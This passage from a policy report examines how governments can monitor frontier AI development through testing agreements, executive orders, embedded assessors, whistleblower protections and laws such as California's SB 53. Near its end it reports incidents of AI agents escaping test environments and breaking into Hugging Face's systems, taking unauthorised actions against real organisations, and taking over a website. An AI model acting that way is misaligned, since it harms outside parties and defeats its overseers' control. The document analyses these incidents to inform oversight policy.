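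Lowering the threshold would not solve this. To catch an experiment as small as the original transformer, a law would have to cover any project that used eight ordinary data-centre chips for half a week. Thousands of students and start-ups do that routinely, so the regulator would receive far more reports than it could read.

### Copies of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments can test the original but lose track of the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee explains that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without revealing its origin. Its investigation found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to trace. A user can also remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

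Download counts give a rough idea of demand. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1. But one download may serve a single hobbyist or a bank with millions of customers, and the count leaves out every copy passed on privately. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) advises policymakers to find out in detail how people use these models before acting. Surveys and purchasing records could help with companies that are willing to answer, but criminals will not answer, so governments may learn of their use only from an attack. According to public reports, the intruder who broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

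### Legal and moral limits on going further

A government could try to close these gaps by requiring researchers to submit papers or weights for review before publishing them. In the United States, such a rule would face constitutional free-speech protections, which are strongest against prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court ruled that there is a heavy presumption against any such restraint and that the government had not overcome it.

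The presumption against blocking publication is not absolute. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had put together largely from unclassified sources. Six months later another publication printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The case for blocking an AI paper would usually be weaker, because its danger would be less certain and less immediate.

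Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. People write and read source code to exchange ideas, and some judges have protected it for that reason. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text.

Export control law also protects open research. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 says the government should leave fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted as far as possible, and use classification where national security requires control. American export rules accordingly exclude published information and research intended for publication. Even the January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. The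 exclusion gives companies an odd incentive to release their models to everyone, since doing so lets them escape such controls.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected. Officials can restrict these freedoms for a sufficiently strong reason, but they must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. That would be hard to show for a duty that applied to every university AI laboratory.

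Officials can still read what scientists publish. The law becomes an obstacle when they want to see work before publication, especially if they can delay it. Requiring a short notice after publication would be much easier to defend than requiring a review beforehand, though American courts also limit what the government can force people to say.

Even lawful monitoring can do harm if researchers think they are under suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies. Prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions, and several of these cases collapsed. Many scientists of Chinese descent became afraid to do research in the United States, and some left. A programme that tracked where AI researchers came from and whom they worked with could have the same effect. If researchers left,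 officials would find them harder to follow abroad, which would defeat the programme's purpose.

### What happened in cryptography

In the 1970s, American intelligence officials had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography and watched academics begin to rediscover it. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break export laws. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee had tried to patent. After protests, it lifted the order within months.

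The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. Some did, but the agency could not stop publication, and the arrangement mattered less as the field grew and spread to other countries.

Secrecy did not stop others from discovering public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the essentials by 1973. GCHQ told the NSA but not the public, and within four years academics at Stanford and MIT had discovered and published it independently.

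The government continued to control exports of encryption software. After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and copies spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters exported the program as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued over a rule that required a licence to put his encryption code online. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first.

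For years, export controls led American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad, and some later security flaws came from software that still supported it. The controls did not stop knowledge of strong encryption from spreading. Controls on open-weight models would probably have similar results. A government could make large cloud companies stop offering a model, but it could not stop people from copying it.

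### What happened in biology

Biologists accepted more oversight, partly because a dangerous virus can escape from a well-meaning researcher's laboratory. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, and influenza researchers voluntarily paused such experiments. But the board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full by June.

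The review came too late to have much effect. The experiments were complete, Fouchier had already presented the results at a conference, and reviewers at two journals had read the manuscripts. American officials had also found no good way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing abroad, and granted him one.

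The US government then moved its checks to an earlier stage. From 2012 it required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a disease easier to transmit. Later rules gave universities part of this work. Because the checks were a condition of public funding, they avoided most of the constitutional problems of a general ban, but they did not cover research funded by others. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. A private company had funded the work, and the American rules did not apply.

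AI has no equivalent of the list of 15 pathogens and toxins. Anyone could have said before the H5N1 experiments began that making bird flu more transmissible was dangerous, but nobody could have said in 2017 that improving machine translation was. A funding agency could still ask about a few results clearly important to governments, such as a large cut in the compute needed to reach a given score, or an AI system that designs better training methods without human help.

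### Can governments live with the gaps?

The strongest reason for leaving most open research alone is that frontier capability still requires large amounts of computing power. Students who discover a better design cannot build a frontier model with it unless they have the help of a large developer or cloud company, which governments can watch more easily. This argument is convincing for universities and individuals, but less so for medium-sized companies. If training methods became three times as efficient, a company with 5,000 H100 chips could train the example model described earlier in less than eight months instead of almost two years. Even when officials can detect a project by its computing use, they learn of the idea behind it only after someone has begun to use it on a large scale.

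Open work is also the easiest to study. This helps a great deal with finished models, which evaluators can run privately, test with their own questions and return to years later. It helps less with ideas, because people could easily read about the transformer and still underestimate its importance.

Governments could learn more from published research by testing the ideas themselves. If an important idea is cheap for its inventors to try, a public institute can afford to try it too. A team with a few hundred chips could reproduce the most promising papers each month at several model sizes and measure whether the benefit grows or shrinks as the models get bigger. The team would miss ideas that work only at very large scale, and would spend most of its time on ideas that turn out not to help, but it would not have to restrict anyone. It would also give officials their own evidence about efficiency,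 which now comes mainly from companies.

Conditions on public grants could reveal some of the remaining university work. An agency might ask its grant holders for a short notice when they find an unusually large gain in efficiency. The notice should be due at publication, because requiring it earlier would bring back the problems of prior review. The notices would not cover privately funded laboratories or most foreign ones. Since private money pays for most frontier research, grant conditions can only supplement other sources.

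Voluntary notice is most promising for open-weight models, because their developers already release some of them in stages. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot planned an 11-day interval for Kimi K3. If such intervals became normal, defenders would have time to prepare and evaluators could publish results before anyone downloaded the model. But developers that expected bad results would have the most reason to skip the interval, and governments have little influence over foreign developers. Governments control how quickly they use the time, but two weeks would not have been enough for the Commerce Department to publish what it knew about DeepSeek-R1.

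## Voluntary access, outside assessors and whistleblowers

Anyone can test an open-weight model once its developer has published it. To test a closed model before release, officials need the developer's help. In the United States and Britain, they mostly get it through testing agreements, memorandums under which a developer voluntarily gives a government body access to a model.

### What happens under a testing agreement

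CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in 2024, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), both continue under updated terms. The others are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the agreements work. A single model goes through roughly these steps:

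1. The developer gives CAISI access before release. It often supplies a version with weaker safeguards or none, because a model that refuses dangerous requests would hide much of what it can do.
2. CAISI tests the model for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some tests can run on classified systems.
3. Officials discuss the results in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes, and the developer learns what the testers found.
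4. The developer decides whether to change the model or its safeguards. CAISI can test the model again after release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that nobody outside the developer could yet use.

In December 2024, CAISI (under its earlier name) and its British counterpart published a joint report on the full version of OpenAI's o1, about two weeks after the model's release. They tested it on cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with older models. In the American cybersecurity tests, o1 solved 45% of the exercises and the best older model solved 35%. The AI development tests are the most relevant to automated research, though they measure skill at set tasks, not how much the developer relies on the model.

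Britain has published the full text of some agreements. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to share information about what they can do, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". That information could include much of the evidence on automated research that outsiders lack. The agreement lasts 36 months but is not legally binding. It sets no minimum period of access, names no tests and gives the government no power over a release.

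The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI is looser, since it provides only that their cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. UK AISI also has agreements with Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research agreement that adds shared data and joint publications. One of the agreement's first subjects is monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer.

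### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models, in consultation with NIST and White House officials.

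The system starts with classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies use these tests to choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order contains no figure for the threshold and does not mention training compute or revenue.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

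The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners, so the government may get the model more than a month before the public does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, went to a small group of partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July. If the government had taken the full 30 days, it would have had access from 27 May, 43 days before the public release.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and still an adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. A month is long enough for standard tests, since METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation, but it leaves much less time than 90 days for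 the developer to fix a serious problem and for officials to retest the model.

The threshold is a more important limitation for a government preparing for human-level AI, because it is based only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could run a research programme but was unremarkable at hacking. The two abilities may well improve together, since both depend on programming, but outsiders cannot check this while the tests and the threshold are secret.

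The White House has kept the framework secret too. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, which expected it to resemble the reviews already under way. On 4 August they presented it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

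In September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret, but warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It also says Congress needs to see the framework to write its own laws.

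### How voluntary the reviews are

The order forbids agencies from interpreting it as authority to require licensing or approval of new models, but the government could already restrict models through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States, and Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

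While those models were still offline, OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 and its release plans. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch on 26 June to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Later that month, Google said it too had given the government a new cybersecurity model before release.

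Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the reviews are voluntary "in name only". The centre is a liberal advocacy group and a strong critic of Trump, but it bases much of its account of GPT-5.6 on OpenAI's own announcement. The events show that the government was willing to take a leading company's best models off the market, which any developer planning a release would have to consider, but they do not prove that OpenAI would have suffered if it had refused. Even before the export controls, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) had suggested that developers consider whether to allow up to 30 days for government access in their release plans.

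In practice, a leading American developer can hardly refuse to show the government a powerful model before releasing it. This helps officials see such models, but it may make companies less candid. A company that expects a worrying result to delay its product has a reason to share less than it would with a government that could only offer advice.

The public has also learned less about the results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration carried out the order. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research. CAISI and UK AISI published joint findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was either partial or temporary.

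### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on how developers should check their own models. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the xAI models. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should assess it. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns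 day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date.

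A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also report to the company's board, so the government may not see what they find. However, the accord applies to training as well as release, so an auditor could examine a model months before it would reach CAISI under the executive order. Some bills in Congress would regulate such audits.

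### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive people), Transluce (which builds tools for examining how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of neural networks).

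| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | External auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Limited to a scope agreed with each organisation | To monitoring and controls, with details left to each company |
| Who receives the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | A committee of the company's board |
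| What the company can withhold | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay | No public rule |

METR's broad access at Anthropic is more likely to turn up something nobody thought to ask about than OpenAI's assessments, which have an agreed scope. But OpenAI's four assessors have a wider range of skills, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish. METR now works inside both companies, so it may eventually be able to compare how far each has automated its research, if their confidentiality rules allow.

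Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work full-time inside the largest American banks. But the law lets bank examiners demand a bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave. METR has no such power and would lose its access if Anthropic ended the arrangement, which gives it a reason not to offend Anthropic. METR is, however, freer to publish its findings than the examiners, who generally have to keep theirs secret.

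The best evidence that such access is valuable is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR needed staff interviews and internal records to make this estimate, so no pre-release test could have produced it. But a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking METR's judgement about AI's role.

A government could solve part of this problem without a new law by asking companies to let assessors send the unredacted reports to CAISI or UK AISI. Companies redact mainly to keep secrets from competitors, and both bodies already handle unreleased models. The companies would still have to agree, and those worried about a delayed release might refuse.

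### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that a company has kept from testers and assessors, such as the existence of a powerful internal model. They can raise a concern inside the company, take it to a government body or go to the press. Their legal protection depends on which route they choose and where they work.

AI companies have sometimes discouraged people from speaking out. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

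California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors of the reports at least once a quarter.

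These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations.

An employee might learn that an internal model now does most of the company's research. A government preparing for superintelligence would want to know this, but the arrangement is not illegal and may not be a specific danger of the kind the Act describes. The employee's position would be stronger if the company had publicly misrepresented the resulting risk, because the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

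Federal law also focuses on violations. People who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence have immunity if their only purpose is to report or help investigate a suspected violation of the law. Those who report that a company has misled its investors can get protection and sometimes a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission. This route may become more useful as AI companies go public and have to describe their progress to shareholders.

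The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no other law. The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away.

British law already protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal, as long as they reasonably believe that it exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act. EU whistleblower law has covered such reports since August 2026. European protections probably do little for an employee in San Francisco, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters.

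Even with good legal protection, whistleblowers would not be a regular source of information, because they come forward rarely, usually see only part of a company's work, and may misunderstand what they see. Governments need staff who can check technical claims quickly and without exposing the person who made them. Whistleblowing could also become rarer as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people may know what is happening.

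### What companies do not have to show

A company that signs a testing agreement still decides which models to offer and when, so officials may test one model thoroughly without knowing that the company has a better one. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no US federal rule requires companies to report internal models or incidents involving them.

The executive order also counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so the period would never begin for a model that a company used only for its own research and didn't plan to release. The order lets developers consult the government about models under development but doesn't require them to. Covino and colleagues want the administration to clarify that the framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. That would help considerably with automated research, although participation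 would still be voluntary.

An incident in July 2026 showed what such reviews can miss. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One model was a version of GPT-5.6, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable than any it had released. The models first tried to escape around 9 July, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public with the government's approval.

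A pre-release review might have shown that GPT-5.6 was good at hacking. But it would not normally examine how securely a company runs its own tests, and officials may not have known about the unreleased model.

OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended, and announced it on 21 July, so no federal agency could have learned about the incident from OpenAI before or while it happened. It is less clear when the government first heard. On 23 July a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Representative Casar's office later published a letter calling OpenAI's 31 August answers about its security incidents insufficient and complaining that the company had not released the logs requested in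 an earlier letter.

Covino and colleagues think the incident was probably too small to trigger the reporting duties in state laws, so what the public knows about it depends on what the companies chose to disclose. They recommend a standard procedure for reporting incidents with internal models, specifying what companies must report, to whom and how soon.

Government testers have had similar trouble. UK AISI disclosed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute then changed its procedures in response. Because it had run the tests itself, it could investigate and publish without waiting for a company to report the incidents. More tests would give governments more evidence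 of this kind, but each test of a dangerous ability carries some risk.

### Does cooperation reveal more than compulsion?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that governments learn more, and sooner, when companies want to help. A legal demand has to specify what it covers, and a company's lawyers may answer it as narrowly as they can. Cooperating engineers can explain an odd result, provide special tools or suggest a better test. The Trump administration prefers this approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

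The testing agreements support this argument. UK AISI credits its results partly to tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI do not make public. The companies gain too. OpenAI notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, and NIST reports that both companies improved their security after joint American and British testing. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. An inspector with a legal order might have found the same weaknesses, but would probably have taken longer to get access.

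Cooperation works well here because both sides want to find the flaw. Their interests differ when the information could delay a product, embarrass the company or help a competitor. Information about an unexpectedly powerful internal model or a sharp acceleration in research could do all three. Voluntary access is therefore least dependable for this kind of information, which a government preparing for superintelligence most needs.

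Governments could combine the two approaches. A short law could require companies to report when they have a powerful model, when they begin using it internally, and when a serious incident occurs. Officials could then rely on the companies' cooperation to examine the model in detail. Bank supervision already works much this way, since examiners have legal powers but also depend on daily conversations with the bank's staff.

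The main risk is that companies would become more guarded once the law was involved. In June and July, the government took two models off the market, and developers still kept offering it new ones. This rough test suggests that access can survive a good deal of pressure, though it does not show how much the companies held back.

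## Reporting duties that have been imposed by law

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report some information, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The US federal government briefly had its own reporting requirement. Britain has no such requirement and relies on its voluntary agreements.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, for example by helping people make weapons. In practice, a company had to report if a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters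 capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they were protecting the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum the Institute for Law & AI wrote while the order was in force, says the Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries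 important to defence. Its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. The order's requirement for reports with no end date was therefore unusual, and Republican politicians and some technology lobbyists questioned whether it was legal. According to the memorandum, their main arguments were weak, but nobody tested them in court.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies had to start reporting by 29 January 2024. The department did not publish its questions, and the public never learned the answers.

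### The quarterly rule

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put these reports on a regular schedule:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or acquired a very large cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months.
2. The bureau would send the company questions about its training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
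3. The bureau could ask for clarification, which the company would have to provide within a week.
4. For the next seven quarters, the company would either report new activity or confirm that there was none.

The six-month outlook was the most useful part of the rule for a government trying to prepare. Officials would have heard about most large training runs before they began, and could have compared several companies' plans. However, the rule would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which were below the reporting threshold.

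President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the proposed rule never took effect.

### Federal powers that remain

Trump's repeal did not change the Defense Production Act itself, so a later president could use section 705 again as long as the Act was in force. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025. A reporting system based on the Act therefore needs further extensions to continue.

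The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud companies' investments in AI developers. A year later its staff published a report that described, among other things, how these deals could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical information. The commission could use the same kind of order to ask about automated research, though a year is a long time to wait for the findings.

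Export controls can also give governments information. A company that needs a licence has to describe what it wants to export, and the controls that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026 gave officials two weeks of close contact with the company. But a government has to know roughly what it is looking for before it uses any of these powers, whereas a regular reporting duty can bring in information that nobody thought to request.

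### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, imposes reporting duties. The bill (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) declares a need for legislation to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to warn policymakers of serious risks from the most advanced systems.

Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have three further duties:

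- They must publish a safety framework, which explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- When they release a frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

Companies publish most of this information, and officials read it along with everyone else. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which companies make similar disclosures directly to regulators.

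The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation came from outside government, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was partly about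 whether the framework's wording was clear. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The internal-use summaries are the part of SB 53 closest to what a government preparing for superintelligence needs, because they cover models that the public cannot use. Companies must send them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, sets out this duty for companies.

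The summaries may still contain little about progress. They concern only catastrophic risk, which the Act limits to three sources: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If AI systems had taken over most of a company's research, the company would have to discuss this only if it had assessed the change as a source of one of those dangers. It would not have to say how much of the research the systems did or how much faster the research was going.

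The company also writes the summary itself, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment or test the model. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal, but an official who receives only a summary would have trouble spotting one.

The compute threshold may also exclude some highly capable models. When California passed SB 53, few models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and lawmakers could expect the most capable future models to do so. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude weakens that expectation. If a company internally uses a highly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold, it may not have to include the model in the summaries. It also would not have to report a critical safety incident involving that model, because SB 53 only encourages such reports for models below the threshold.

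California has published nothing from these summaries, and the Act does not require it to. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report every year from January 2027, but only on critical safety incidents.

### How California learned of 80 incidents

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the first serious test of the incident rules. The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the local news outlet Mission Local. Under the Act, most kinds of critical safety incident count only if they involve a death or an injury, or harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens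 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Legislators had narrowed the definition to actual harm in late amendments, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover cases in which models at Anthropic and Meta accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The governor's spokesperson replied that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law.

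California learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A group of 15 states had also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

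Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The suit accuses OpenAI of engaging in unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on these accusations.

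If the figures are right, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents. But the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and the state cannot easily tell, because it says OpenAI refused to describe all of them. According to the complaint, the company also answered the subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even with a legal order, a government may therefore get only a number at first, and the details only after months in court.

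The investigation also began partly by luck, because Hugging Face noticed the attack. If the agents had broken out without harming another company, the attorney general might have had no reason to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government and to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

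### New York and Illinois

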